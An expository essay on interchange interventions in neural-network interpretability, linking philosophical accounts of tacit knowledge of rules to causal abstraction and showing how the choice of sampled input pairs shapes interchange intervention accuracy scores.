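# Choosing test inputs for interchange interventions, and tacit knowledge of rules with unbounded domains

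## Tacit knowledge as a common cause, and how interchange interventions test for it

As some philosophers of language used the term in the 1980s, a speaker has tacit knowledge of a rule when one internal state explains how they handle all the cases the rule covers, even though they could not state the rule. For example, English speakers put a plural verb after a plural subject, but few of them could write down a rule of agreement that gets the awkward cases right. To say that they tacitly know such a rule is to claim that the same internal state helps cause them to say both "the keys are" and "the dogs are".

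An interchange intervention is an experiment on an artificial neural network, a program that computes an output from an input through many intermediate numbers. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of those numbers with the values they take on a different input, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis about the network's workings predicts. Experimenters can't do this with any precision to a human speaker, but they can do it at any point in a network, so they can test by intervening the kind of claim about inner causes that philosophers could only approach through indirect evidence.

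### A language of one hundred sentences

The philosophical idea grew out of attempts, associated with Donald Davidson and Michael Dummett, to write a theory of meaning for a natural language. Such a theory has finitely many axioms about words and ways of combining them, and the meaning of every sentence follows from these axioms. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, lists the questions that people hoped such a theory would help with: how speakers with finite abilities can understand a potential infinity of sentences, how anyone learns a language in a finite time, and how anyone understands a sentence they have never met. These questions are about actual speakers, so the axioms have to correspond to something in speakers, and it is hard to say what.

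In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981, reprinted in 2010), Gareth Evans argued against the obvious answer that speakers believe the axioms without realising it. His example, which Wright retells, is a rat that has learned to avoid a food that once made it sick. One might casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only keeps the rat away from the food. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from their family, or swallow a tiny and growing dose each day to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and want. Tacit knowledge of an axiom about the word "bald" looks much more like the rat's aversion, because it helps the speaker only with sentences that contain "bald". Evans describes the state as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs". *Tacit knowledge of theories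 of meaning?* (2020), an essay on this debate, quotes the passage from the 1981 paper.

So Evans kept the phrase "tacit knowledge" but gave up the idea that it is a kind of belief. On his account, a speaker's tacit knowledge is a set of dispositions. Evans specified which dispositions by using a toy language small enough to write out in full.

The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are exactly 100 sentences. Suppose *a* stands for John, *b* stands for Harry, *F* means bald and *G* means happy. Then *Fa* means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

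Two different theories assign these sentences their meanings. The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. For example, one axiom says that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald, and another says that *Fb* is true if and only if Harry is bald. The word-by-word theory has 21 axioms: ten for what the names stand for, ten for what the predicates are true of, and one for putting them together (a sentence is true if and only if the predicate is true of whatever the name stands for). The theories agree on all 100 sentences, so no fact about what the sentences mean is a reason to prefer either theory. Evans asked whether some fact about the speaker could be a reason to prefer one.

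### One state behind each disposition

Wright reproduces Evans's definition of tacitly knowing an axiom. Put into words, the clause for the name *a* runs like this:

> A speaker tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if and only if the speaker has the following disposition. For any predicate Φ and any condition Ψ, if the speaker tacitly knows that Φ is true of exactly the things that are Ψ, then on hearing the sentence Φ*a* the speaker will take it to be true just when John is Ψ.

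The clause for a predicate swaps the roles of name and predicate. A speaker tacitly knows that *F* is true of the bald if and only if, for any name α and any bearer *x*, if the speaker tacitly knows that α stands for *x* and hears *F*α, they will take it to be true just when *x* is bald.

The clause for *a* covers all ten sentences in which *a* occurs because it applies to "any predicate" and doesn't mention *F* or *G* specifically. If Φ is *F* and Ψ is "bald", the speaker takes *Fa* to be true just when John is bald. If Φ is *G* and Ψ is "happy", the speaker takes *Ga* to be true just when John is happy. The same disposition applies to all ten sentences, and it prepares the speaker to interpret *a* with any other predicate they know.

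Each clause mentions tacit knowledge of the other kind of word, and Wright objects that this is circular. He thinks a proper account of a disposition should say what it is a disposition to do and when it will show, without relying on a second disposition that is defined in terms of the first. He grants that the circle reflects how people ordinarily think about understanding a word. On that view, to understand a name is to understand sentences that contain it, given an understanding of the rest of the sentence. The circle matters less to someone who can look for the underlying states directly.

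A worse problem is that the definition, read as a bare conditional about behaviour, does not exclude the list theory. A speaker who had memorised 100 unrelated facts would also give the right verdict on *Fa*, on *Ga*, and on the other eight sentences with *a*, so the generalisation over predicates would hold of this speaker too, as the sum of ten separate truths. Evans therefore required dispositions in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, in which ascribing a disposition means ascribing an underlying state that causes the behaviour. On this reading, the list theory ascribes 100 states to the speaker and the word-by-word theory ascribes 20. Each sentence draws on two of the 20, one for its name and one for its predicate, and each state is used in ten sentences. Tacit knowledge then becomes a claim about a common cause, meaning a single internal state or mechanism that helps produce every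 response the rule covers.

But the word-by-word theory had 21 axioms. Wright pointed out that the axiom for combining names and predicates has no state of its own, because anyone with the other 20 dispositions already handles the combinations correctly, even though the theory would not work without that axiom. The 2020 essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a variant that fits the count better, in which each predicate axiom includes the combining rule, leaving 20 axioms. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring the parts of a mind from the parts of a theory. Wright sees no reason to assume in advance that axioms match one to one with the physical states that realise them.

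Evans proposed telling 20 states from 100 by looking at how people learn and lose sentences. A learner who has mastered *Fa*, *Fb* and *Ga* and then understands *Gb* at first hearing behaves as if each word had its own state. So does a patient who loses *Fa* through illness or damage along with the other sentences that contain *a* or *F*. Evans thought neurophysiology would eventually settle the matter. Wright doubts this, because evidence from learning and loss would decide which neurophysiological theory people accepted in the first place.

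The evidence from loss is weaker than it looks. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a speaker invented by Martin Davies, who took up Evans's account in the 1980s. This speaker has memorised the list and keeps it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, one sentence to a cell. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive, and a single failure in the supply can wipe out a whole row or column. The speaker can therefore lose every sentence with *a* at once, exactly like someone who has lost the word, even though the grid only ever held separate sentences. Those sentences are lost together because their cells share a nutrient supply, not because they draw on shared information about John.

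Davies's remedy was to look at revision instead of loss. Suppose the speaker comes to think that *a* stands for somebody else. If one state holds what *a* stands for, all ten sentences should change together, each to the right new content. In the grid, rewriting one cell changes only one sentence. According to the essay, this may not settle the question, because Davies gives no reason why a more elaborate grid could not mimic revision too. That's a fair objection, but revision is much harder to mimic than loss. A revision has to give every sentence it reaches a different and correct content, while a failed supply only has to destroy things.

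Wright also objects that even if the data on learning and loss all came out as Evans hoped, they need not favour a theory with axioms about *meaning*. One could keep the bare list and add the non-semantic claim that a single physical state takes part in the speaker's responses to every sentence containing *a*. Whatever this objection implies for Evans's account of theories of meaning, an experiment on a network can test that kind of claim.

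### Causal systematicity

In 1990 Davies restated the demand in general terms and considered whether neural networks could meet it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, quotes his definition and applies it to large language models. Davies asks whether transitions from input to output that share a pattern also have a common causal explanation that corresponds to the pattern, that is, whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If it does, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern.

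Whether a network is systematic depends on which pattern we mean, because a system may be systematic relative to one pattern and unsystematic relative to another that runs through the same sentences. For example, a speaker of Evans's language could have a single state for each name but no general grasp of baldness, only a separate state for *F*-next-to-*a*, another for *F*-next-to-*b*, and so on. This speaker would have a common cause for the sentences with *a* but none for the sentences with *F*.

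Davies was after something between two familiar notions of knowing a rule. At the weak end is mere conformity. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, and it conforms equally well to a rule about slitted and round pupils, for as long as the two features go together in the pictures. A floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would separate the rules, but the result would still be a description of behaviour, with no word about what inside the network produces it. At the strong end is a rule that somebody has written into a database, which the program looks up. Tacit knowledge requires no written rule, only a real structure that does a rule's work. (Davies added that inputs and outputs must be open to description as meaning something, and that the inputs a rule covers must share a property that brings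 the common factor into play.)

Another of Budding's examples is a small network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about tourist attractions. There are many ways to ask where the Eiffel Tower is. A causally systematic network handles all of them with one process, while a network that has memorised its prompts has a separate path to "Paris" for each. Both networks give the same answers, but an experimenter can tell them apart by intervening. Altering the shared process should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas altering one path in the memorising network changes only one answer.

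Meng and colleagues ran something close to this experiment in 2022. They located the layers of a language model that seemed to hold facts of this kind, then edited the weights there (the numbers fixed by training). After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt and to most paraphrases of it, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that the edited part works as a causal common factor, and it is the right kind of evidence. But as Budding acknowledges, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network work about as well. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was originally stored in the edited place, since the edit may have written something new that overrides the old.

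### Copying a state from one input to another

An interchange intervention leaves the network's weights unchanged and uses only values that the network itself produces on some other input. A tutorial post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that always adds three numbers correctly. The aim is to find out how the network computes the sum.

Suppose somebody guesses that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third aside, and adds it at the end. This guess, written as variables and the causal relations between them, is the high-level model. It has one variable, *S*, for the partial sum and another for the number set aside. Testing the model also requires an alignment, which maps each variable to the part of the network's internal state that plays its role. The network in the example has three hidden units between input and output, and the proposed alignment maps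 *S* to the third unit.

The experimenter now picks two inputs. The base input, whose processing the experimenter will alter, is 1, 3, 5, with a sum of 9 and a partial sum of 4. The source input, which supplies the copied state, is 4, 5, 6, with a sum of 15 and a partial sum of 9. If *S* takes its source value while everything else stays as it was in the base, the high-level model's output is 9 + 5 = 14. To perform the same operation on the network, the experimenter runs it on the source, records the value of the third unit, and then runs it on the base with the third unit overwritten by that value. If the output is 14, that is some evidence for the guess.

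14 is a good result because it is the right answer to neither input. If the third unit had played no part in the sum, the output would have stayed at 9, and if it had carried the entire answer, the output would have been 15. To produce 14, the network must take the first two numbers from the source and the third number from the base, which would be strange unless something in it corresponded to the partial sum.

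One pair of inputs is not much to go on, so experimenters repeat the swap over many pairs and count. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of sampled pairs on which the altered network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For *n* pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = H(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\,\big]$$

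where $N(b \leftarrow s)$ is the network's output on *b* with the aligned part copied over from *s*, $H(b \leftarrow s)$ is the output of the high-level model after the corresponding swap, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ. If they agree on all inputs, and for every variable, the high-level model is what the Stanford AI Lab calls a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment.

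A network's IIA can differ from its ordinary accuracy. A network that began by adding the *second* and third numbers would always return correct sums but fail the test just described. The Stanford AI Lab credits Geiger and colleagues (2022) with showing that real networks can have perfect behavioural accuracy and imperfect IIA. This is the gap between conformity and tacit knowledge, which IIA quantifies.

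A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the alignment may be wrong. The variable may well exist elsewhere in the network or be spread over several units. A large network has an astronomical number of possible alignments, as the Stanford AI Lab acknowledges, and researchers narrow the search with rougher tools such as probes (small models trained to read particular information from an internal state). A failed swap is therefore evidence against the high-level model and the alignment taken together.

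### Swapping the number of a subject

Subject-verb agreement in English is a simple linguistic example. The high-level model has one internal variable, Number, which is singular or plural. The subject of the sentence determines Number, which determines the form of the verb. The alignment maps Number to some part of the network's state just after it has processed the subject. The source input is "the keys" and the base input is "the key".

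1. Run the network on "the keys". It predicts "are" as the next word. Record the value of the aligned part.
2. Run the network on "the key". Left to itself, it predicts "is".
3. Run it on "the key" again, but overwrite the aligned part with the value recorded from "the keys". Leave every other part of the state as "the key" produced it.
4. Read off the verb. In the high-level model Number is now plural, so the prediction is "are".

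If the network switches to "are", the swap counts as a success. If it still produces "is", either the aligned part does not carry number, or the rest of the network does not use the number information from that part, perhaps because that information also reaches the verb by another route.

Unlike in the sums, the source here produces the expected answer, "are", without any intervention. If the aligned part were large enough to include the whole of "the keys", noun and all, the swap would succeed even in a network that had memorised a verb for each noun separately, because the network would in effect be processing a different sentence. A better design gives each input its own verb to inflect. For example, the base could be "the key" with the verb "open", and the source "the dogs" with the verb "bark". If the swap carries only number, the altered network should produce "open", whereas the base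 alone gives "opens" and the source alone gives "bark". As with 14, neither input could have supplied the answer by itself.

### What a common cause predicts

The same test applies to Evans's hundred sentences. The high-level model is the word-by-word theory, with one variable for whom the name stands for and another for what the predicate means. The base is *Fa*, John is bald, and the source is *Gb*, Harry is happy. If the part aligned with the name is copied from the source run into the base run, a network that works as the theory describes should respond as if its input were *Fb*, Harry is bald. The same copy should also succeed with *Ga* or *Ha* as the base, since the state for a name is supposed to be used whatever the predicate. A network that has memorised the list has no such part, and changing whatever produces its response to *Fa* leaves its responses to the other 99 sentences unchanged.

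This swap resembles Davies's revision far more than it resembles a loss, because it replaces one piece of content with another. It tests whether the rest of the system uses the new content correctly. The nutrient-fed grid would fail this test, even though it imitates loss so well.

Evans had in mind a lasting state, which a speaker has even when asleep, whereas the value an experimenter copies from "the keys" is computed afresh for each input. The network's lasting state is its weights, including those that read number off the aligned part and turn it into a verb form. Evidence about the copied value is evidence about these weights only if the same swap, at the same place, works for many inputs, because then the same weights must be reading number in all of them. A single successful swap could also come from weights that do this only for "key".

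The hypothesis of a common cause predicts that, with the alignment fixed, swaps will work across the entire domain of the rule (the set of inputs that fall under it). The number of "the keys" should work when swapped into "the key", "the dog" or "the child", and so should the number of any other plural subject. If the network has separate causes, a swap that works for one base should fail on bases that depend on a different cause. Many intermediate cases are possible, such as a network with one mechanism for short, common subjects and others for the rest.

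For Evans's language, an experimenter could test every pair, since 100 bases and 100 sources make 10,000 ordered pairs for each of the two variables. This is impossible for English agreement, because the rule covers infinitely many subjects, including those that recursion can keep lengthening, so any score comes from pairs the experimenter chose. Before choosing them, the experimenter has to decide which inputs the rule covers, which is not obvious when the supposed knower cannot state the rule.

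## An interchange score is an average over chosen pairs of inputs

In a language of one hundred sentences, an experimenter can try every swap and require all of them to succeed. The formal theory of causal abstraction starts from this requirement. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) relaxes it by measuring the average success rate, which depends on which pairs of inputs the experimenter samples.

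### Agreement on every admitted intervention

What does it take for a physical system to carry out a given computation? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer this old question from the philosophy of mind with an equation. Let *N* be the network, *H* the high-level model, and *i* an intervention that fixes part of the network's state. Then *H* is an exact abstraction of *N* when

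$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) \quad \text{for every admitted intervention } i$$

Run gives the values of all the variables once the altered computation has finished. The alignment supplies ω and τ. ω turns an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the high-level model, and τ turns a complete state of the network into values for the high-level variables. We can therefore get high-level values either by intervening on the network, running it and translating the result with τ, or by translating the intervention with ω and running the high-level model. For an exact abstraction, both methods always give the same values.

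For the earlier swap on the network that adds three numbers, ω maps overwriting the third hidden unit to setting the partial sum *S* to 9. The equation holds for this swap if the network's final state translates into *S* = 9 and a total of 14. The abstraction is exact only if the equation holds for every admitted *i*.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through a case small enough to check completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is one of three kinds. The right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it compares the two. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81 runs without a swap, 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one variable, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations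 for a swap of both variables from two separate sources. Geiger and colleagues wrote the network's weights by hand so that the equation would hold, and they provide code that verifies it for all of these interventions.

### Why even exact abstraction depends on the inputs

A hidden unit in that network can in principle hold any real number, but 81 inputs can put it into at most 81 different states. An interchange intervention copies a state that the network reaches on some input, so it never installs any of the others. Geiger and colleagues build this limit into their definition by having the alignment assign high-level values only to states that some input produces. The remaining states have no interpretation. They also allow a recursive version, which copies a state from a run that an earlier swap has already altered. This reaches a few more states but still starts from actual inputs. Earlier,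 stricter definitions required an interpretation for every possible state.

So "every admitted intervention" means every intervention one can build from a given set of inputs. Adding a fourth shape creates new states to copy and new bases to copy them into, so an abstraction that was exact for three shapes may fail for four, even though the network hasn't changed.

The limit makes sense because, if an experimenter forces a network into a state it never enters by itself and the output is nonsense, the result may have little to do with how the network handles real inputs. Some experimenters instead add random noise to the numbers that encode the input words, but they must still choose how much noise to add. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, in an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, the set of components that seemed important changed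 with the amount of noise.

### From "every" to "on average"

For most rules nobody can run every admitted intervention, and few trained networks would pass if somebody did. IIA therefore replaces "for every" with an expected value. Let *P* be the intervention distribution, which gives the probability of drawing a particular base *b*, source *s* and set of swapped variables *X*. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA}_P = \mathbb{E}_{(b,s,X)\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,N(b \leftarrow_X s) = H(b \leftarrow_X s)\,\big]\Big]$$

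where the inner bracket counts successes as before. The share of successes in a finite sample of pairs is an estimate of this number. (A swap of several variables may use a different source for each, in which case *s* stands for the whole list of sources.)

The exact definition compares all the high-level variables, whereas IIA compares only outputs. In Geiger and colleagues' general scheme, IIA is one of many measures of approximate abstraction. Each measure combines a similarity score for two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarises the scores. For IIA, the similarity score is whether the outputs match, and the statistic is the mean. The distribution is not specified, so two experimenters can report different quantities as "the IIA" of the same network under the same alignment.

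The most basic decision in choosing *P* is its support, the set of pairs that can be drawn. A pair outside the support has no effect on the score. If all the subjects in a test of agreement look like "the key" and "the dogs", the score doesn't measure how well swaps work on "the key to the cabinets", where a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. Experimenters often narrow the support for good reasons. For instance, many discard the inputs that the network gets wrong without any intervention, because a failed swap on such an input may have nothing to do with the alignment.

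Within the support, the experimenter must decide how often to use each pair. Even equal weighting involves a choice, because weighting sentences equally is different from weighting sentence types equally. Natural text has its own frequencies, with short subjects far more common than long ones. If a rule covers infinitely many sentences, they can't all have equal weight, because the probabilities must add up to one. Giving every sentence the same positive probability would make the sum infinite, and giving every sentence probability zero would make it zero. Any distribution over such a domain therefore gives most of its weight to some finite set of sentences, and the total weight of sentences longer than *n* words shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

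An experimenter can also choose each source to suit its base, rather than drawing the two independently. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public collection of tests for methods of this kind, does this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark supplies the counterfactual input for each original input, so everyone who uses it runs the same pairs. This makes results comparable, but the scores apply only to those pairs.

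*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on the pairs used to *train* an alignment. Shuffling which source went with which base, while keeping everything else in the list the same, lowered accuracy slightly, from 89.94 to 89.87 per cent when the training target came from the network itself, and from 91.40 to 90.06 per cent when it was the correct counterfactual answer. In evaluation, by contrast, changing the pairing can change the score a lot even if the alignment stays the same, as the arithmetic for a toy task below illustrates.

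The last decision is which variables to swap. If an experimenter drew uniformly from all the interventions on the shape-matching network, more than 97 per cent of the draws would swap both variables at once, because there are many more ways to do that. The average would then barely reflect a failure that appeared only in single swaps. Base and source can also be the same input. Copying a state onto itself changes nothing, and Geiger and colleagues point out that IIA then reduces to ordinary accuracy. A distribution that often draws identical inputs therefore mixes a behavioural test into what looks like a causal one.

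### Average error and worst-case error

Taking the mean is itself a choice. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, begin with the maximum. They take a measure *d* of the distance between two high-level states, compare the two routes for every intervention *i* and every background condition *u*, and record the largest gap:

$$d_{\max} = \max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(\tau(N(u,i)),\; H(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))\big)$$

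where $\tau_U$ translates the background conditions in the way that makes the result as small as possible. In an interchange experiment, the background condition is the base input. If the largest gap is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction. For α = 0 this is the exact definition again.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how far apart the mean and maximum error can be. The low-level system adds two whole numbers. The high-level model represents only multiples of ten, so it rounds both numbers down before adding them. For 12 and 25, the true sum is 37, which rounds down to 30, and the high-level model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the true sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model gives 30. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, and zero otherwise.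 If all combinations are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, while the worst-case error is 10. If most of the numbers in the test ended in 0 or 1, the average would drop almost to zero, but the worst case would still be 10.

Beckers and colleagues argue that an abstraction is often meant to leave out rare cases at the lower level. The ideal gas law, for example, applies to gases in equilibrium. When people set a room to 70°F, they don't worry that one corner might be boiling and the rest frozen, with an average of 70°F. To give such cases less weight, Beckers and colleagues introduced an "intervention distribution". They use the term more narrowly than it has been used so far, to mean only how likely each low-level intervention is to be the one that carries out a given high-level intervention. Their measure averages over background conditions and these low-level variants, but still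 takes the maximum, or worst case, over the high-level interventions.

For agreement, the high-level interventions are setting Number to singular and setting it to plural. Many low-level interventions carry out the second, since the experimenter can copy the state from "the keys", "the dogs" or any other plural subject. The mixed measure averages over sources and bases, separately for singular and plural, and takes the worse result. Suppose that 99 per cent of swaps to plural succeed but only 80 per cent of swaps to singular do. A pooled average with equal weights gives 89.5 per cent, and it rises if swaps to plural are more common in the sample. The mixed measure gives an error of 20 per cent whatever the proportion of swaps to plural.

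Evans's definition is closer to a worst-case measure than to an average. His clause for the name *a* covers "any predicate", so a speaker who interprets *a* correctly with nine predicates and wrongly with a tenth lacks the disposition he defined, although their average is 90 per cent. A claim about all predicates requires a worst-case error of zero over the entire domain. An average of one also implies this if the domain is finite and every pair has a positive probability. An average of 0.99 doesn't show how close the speaker is to meeting the requirement, because the errors may be scattered noise or may all come from one predicate for which the speaker has no common cause at all.

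The strict maximum is too coarse a measure, though. When each swap simply succeeds or fails, the worst-case error is either 0 or 1, so a network that fails on one pair in a million gets the same result as a network that always fails. Human speakers sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are" by mistake, and few people would conclude that they have no rule of agreement. Averaging the error within each kind of input and reporting the highest average seems a better compromise. It tolerates occasional errors, but good results on a common kind of input can't hide failures on a rare one. The experimenter still has to decide what counts as a kind.

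Sampling also cannot establish a worst case. If 1,000 independently drawn pairs produce no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent under the distribution they were drawn from. Every pair in some class could still fail, provided the class is rare enough under that distribution.

Some researchers have begun to prove worst-case bounds instead of estimating them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies circuits, subsets of a network's parts that are thought to perform a particular task. It calls a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output at *every* point of a continuous region, such as a small ball around each of several chosen inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study simplified replacement networks, which researchers train to make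 a language model's internal features readable. In five model families, small input changes that barely affected meaning were enough to change the dominant features, and therefore the interpretation. Ladner and Althoff then compute an upper bound on the gap between the replacement and the original. Neither method covers interchange interventions, and the circuit guarantee holds only within the region that researchers chose.

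### A worked example: one network, many scores

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with a known solution. Each prompt contains five solved examples followed by a new row of six tokens, *t*₀ to *t*₅. Three facts about the row determine the answer:

- *o*₁ is true if *t*₂ and *t*₄ are different.
- *o*₂ is true if *t*₀ and *t*₅ are different.
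- *o*₃ is true if *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the same.

The right answer, *o*₅, is "(*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃". The trained model answered 99.7 per cent of test prompts correctly, and Li and colleagues discarded the prompts it got wrong. Correct answers alone do not show how the model reaches them, because "(*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃)" gives the same answer for every row.

Li and colleagues deliberately began with a crude high-level model whose only variable besides the input was the answer *o*₅. They looked for a direction in the network's internal state that carries this variable. They found one at the last position in the prompt that worked almost perfectly, and another at an earlier position, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

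A score of 0.78 is hard to interpret by itself. It could mean that the state carries the answer with a lot of noise. Li and colleagues sorted the inputs by whether swaps between them succeeded. Swaps mostly worked between inputs that agreed on whether "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was true, and did much worse between inputs that differed on it. A separate search over all the variables located *o*₃ at the same position and layer. So the state there probably carries *o*₃, which is only one ingredient of the answer.

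If that is right, we can calculate what the score should be. Li and colleagues do not report this calculation, which is our own. Suppose the aligned state tracks only *o*₃ and the rest of the network works perfectly. Let *c* be "*o*₁ and *o*₂", and let *p* be the probability that *c* is true. Let *o*₃ be true half the time, independently of *c*, and draw base and source independently from the same inputs.

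1. According to the high-level model, swapping *o*₅ should give the source's answer, which is "*c* of the source, or *o*₃ of the source".
2. In the network, the swap brings over only *o*₃. The value of *c* still comes from the base, so the output is "*c* of the base, or *o*₃ of the source".
3. If *o*₃ is true in the source, both expressions are true, and the swap counts as a success.
4. If *o*₃ is false in the source, the prediction is the source's *c* and the output is the base's *c*. The swap succeeds only if these are equal.

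A swap therefore fails exactly when *o*₃ is false in the source *and* base and source differ in *c*. The first condition has probability 1/2. The second has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), because either input can be the one in which *c* is true. Multiplying them gives a failure rate of *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = 1 - p(1-p)$$

| Which pairs the experimenter draws | IIA |
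|---|---|
| Independent, *c* true in half of the inputs | 0.75 |
| Independent, *c* true in a quarter of the inputs | 0.8125 |
| Independent, *c* true in 1 per cent of the inputs | 0.99 |
| *c* false in every input | 1 |
| Only pairs that differ in *c* | 0.5 |

In the experiment, *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ were each true about half the time. If *o*₁ and *o*₂ are independent, *c* is true in a quarter of the inputs, and the formula gives 0.8125, which is close to the measured 0.78. A *p* near 0.33 would explain the difference, and so would a learned direction that transfers *o*₃ slightly imperfectly.

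The network and the alignment are the same in every row of the table. The state carries *o*₃. The score of 0.99 is high because *o*₃ equals the answer in nearly all the sampled inputs, and someone who saw only that score would probably conclude that the state carries the answer.

When *c* is always false, the abstraction is exact. The answer on those inputs is *o*₃, so a state that tracks *o*₃ does everything that a state for the answer should do. If we add two inputs in which *o*₃ is false, one with *c* true and one with *c* false, both put the aligned part into the same state. But the right answer is True for the first and False for the second, so that state would need two high-level values at once. Geiger and colleagues mention this possibility in general terms and note that the abstraction then fails for that alignment. In the toy task, adding these two inputs is enough to make an exact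 abstraction fail, but the average hardly changes if they are rare.

The formula never falls below 0.75 for any *p*. With independent draws, at least half of all pairs agree in *c*, and swaps between them always succeed. When *c* is true in both inputs, the answer is True with or without the swap, so these successes carry no information about the alignment. To test whether the state carries *c*, an experimenter has to choose the pairs deliberately. Let *q* be the probability that base and source differ in *c*. If *o*₃ in the source is still true half the time whether or not they differ, the score is 1 − *q*/2.

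Suppose that *c* is true in a quarter of the bases and a quarter of the sources. Matching every base with a source that has the same *c* gives a score of 1. Mismatching them as often as those frequencies allow makes *q* equal to 0.5 and lowers the score to 0.75, although only the pairing has changed. If the experimenter draws only mismatched pairs whose source has *o*₃ false, every swap fails and the score is 0. Under the assumptions of the derivation, mixing such pairs with matched ones can produce any score between 0 and 1.

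Each of these numbers is the correct IIA for its own distribution, so a score reported without its distribution is incomplete. For the toy task, a complete report might read "0.81 for swaps of the answer variable at this position and layer, on inputs that the model answers correctly, with base and source drawn independently and *c* true in a quarter of inputs". It would help to add that the score drops to 0.5 on pairs that differ in *c*, because readers can't recover that figure from the average.

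*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes reporting an expected score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, with a confidence interval around the estimate. The interval remains valid even if the experimenter watches the results come in, or samples more heavily from suspected failures and corrects for this with weights. It accounts for the uncertainty from running a limited number of pairs, but does not show whether the chosen distribution is a good test. In the toy task, for example, 10,000 independent pairs with *c* true in 1 per cent of inputs would give a very narrow interval around 0.99.

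## How sampling raises or lowers the score

In the toy logic task, the same alignment could get any score between 0 and 1, depending on which input pairs were chosen. Sampling in real experiments rarely distorts the score that much, but it can distort it in more ways, and correcting one distortion often introduces another.

### Pairs on which doing nothing succeeds

Suppose an experimenter is looking for the variable Number but picks a part of the network that carries no information about number. The base is "the key" and the source is "the child". Both are singular, so the high-level model predicts "is" after the swap. The network also produces "is", because the swap changed nothing relevant, and the experimenter records a success.

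A pair is uninformative when the high-level model predicts the same output with or without the swap. On such a pair an intervention with no effect scores as correct, provided the network handles the base correctly by itself. If the experimenter draws base and source independently, and a share *r* of all subjects are singular, then both are singular with probability *r*² and both are plural with probability (1 − *r*)². The share of uninformative pairs is

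$$a = r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

A useless alignment scores 0.50 when singular and plural subjects are equally common (*r* = 0.5) and 0.82 when nine subjects in ten are singular (*r* = 0.9).

To correct for this, let *s* be the success rate on the informative pairs, and assume for now that every swap on an uninformative pair succeeds. Then IIA = *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and solving for *s* gives

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{IIA} - a}{1 - a}$$

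(Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two raters agree beyond chance, has the same form.) The correction matters most when one value is rare, as these values for a raw score of 0.91 show:

| Share of singular subjects | Uninformative pairs | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.05 |

A corrected score of 0.50 still has more than one explanation. With independent draws, half of the informative pairs go from singular to plural and half from plural to singular, whatever *r* is. An alignment therefore gets 0.50 if it always succeeds in one direction and never in the other, or if it succeeds half the time in both. Reporting a separate score for each direction is useful because it distinguishes these cases.

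The formula for *a* assumes independent draws from one population. For any other design, the experimenter can count the uninformative pairs by running the high-level model alone, with and without the swap, which takes very little compute. The correction also makes a riskier assumption, that swaps on uninformative pairs always succeed. If only 95 per cent of them succeed and *a* is 0.82, the corrected score is about 0.23 too low, so an alignment that never fails on an informative pair would get 0.77. With the same *a*, an intervention that destroys the state, so that the network outputs "is" or "are" at random, has a raw score of 0.5 and a corrected score of about −1.8.

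So it is better to report both success rates than to rely on the formula. Uninformative pairs still test whether a swap does damage. Copying number from "the dogs" into "the keys" should change nothing, so if the verb changes, the aligned part probably carries more than number.

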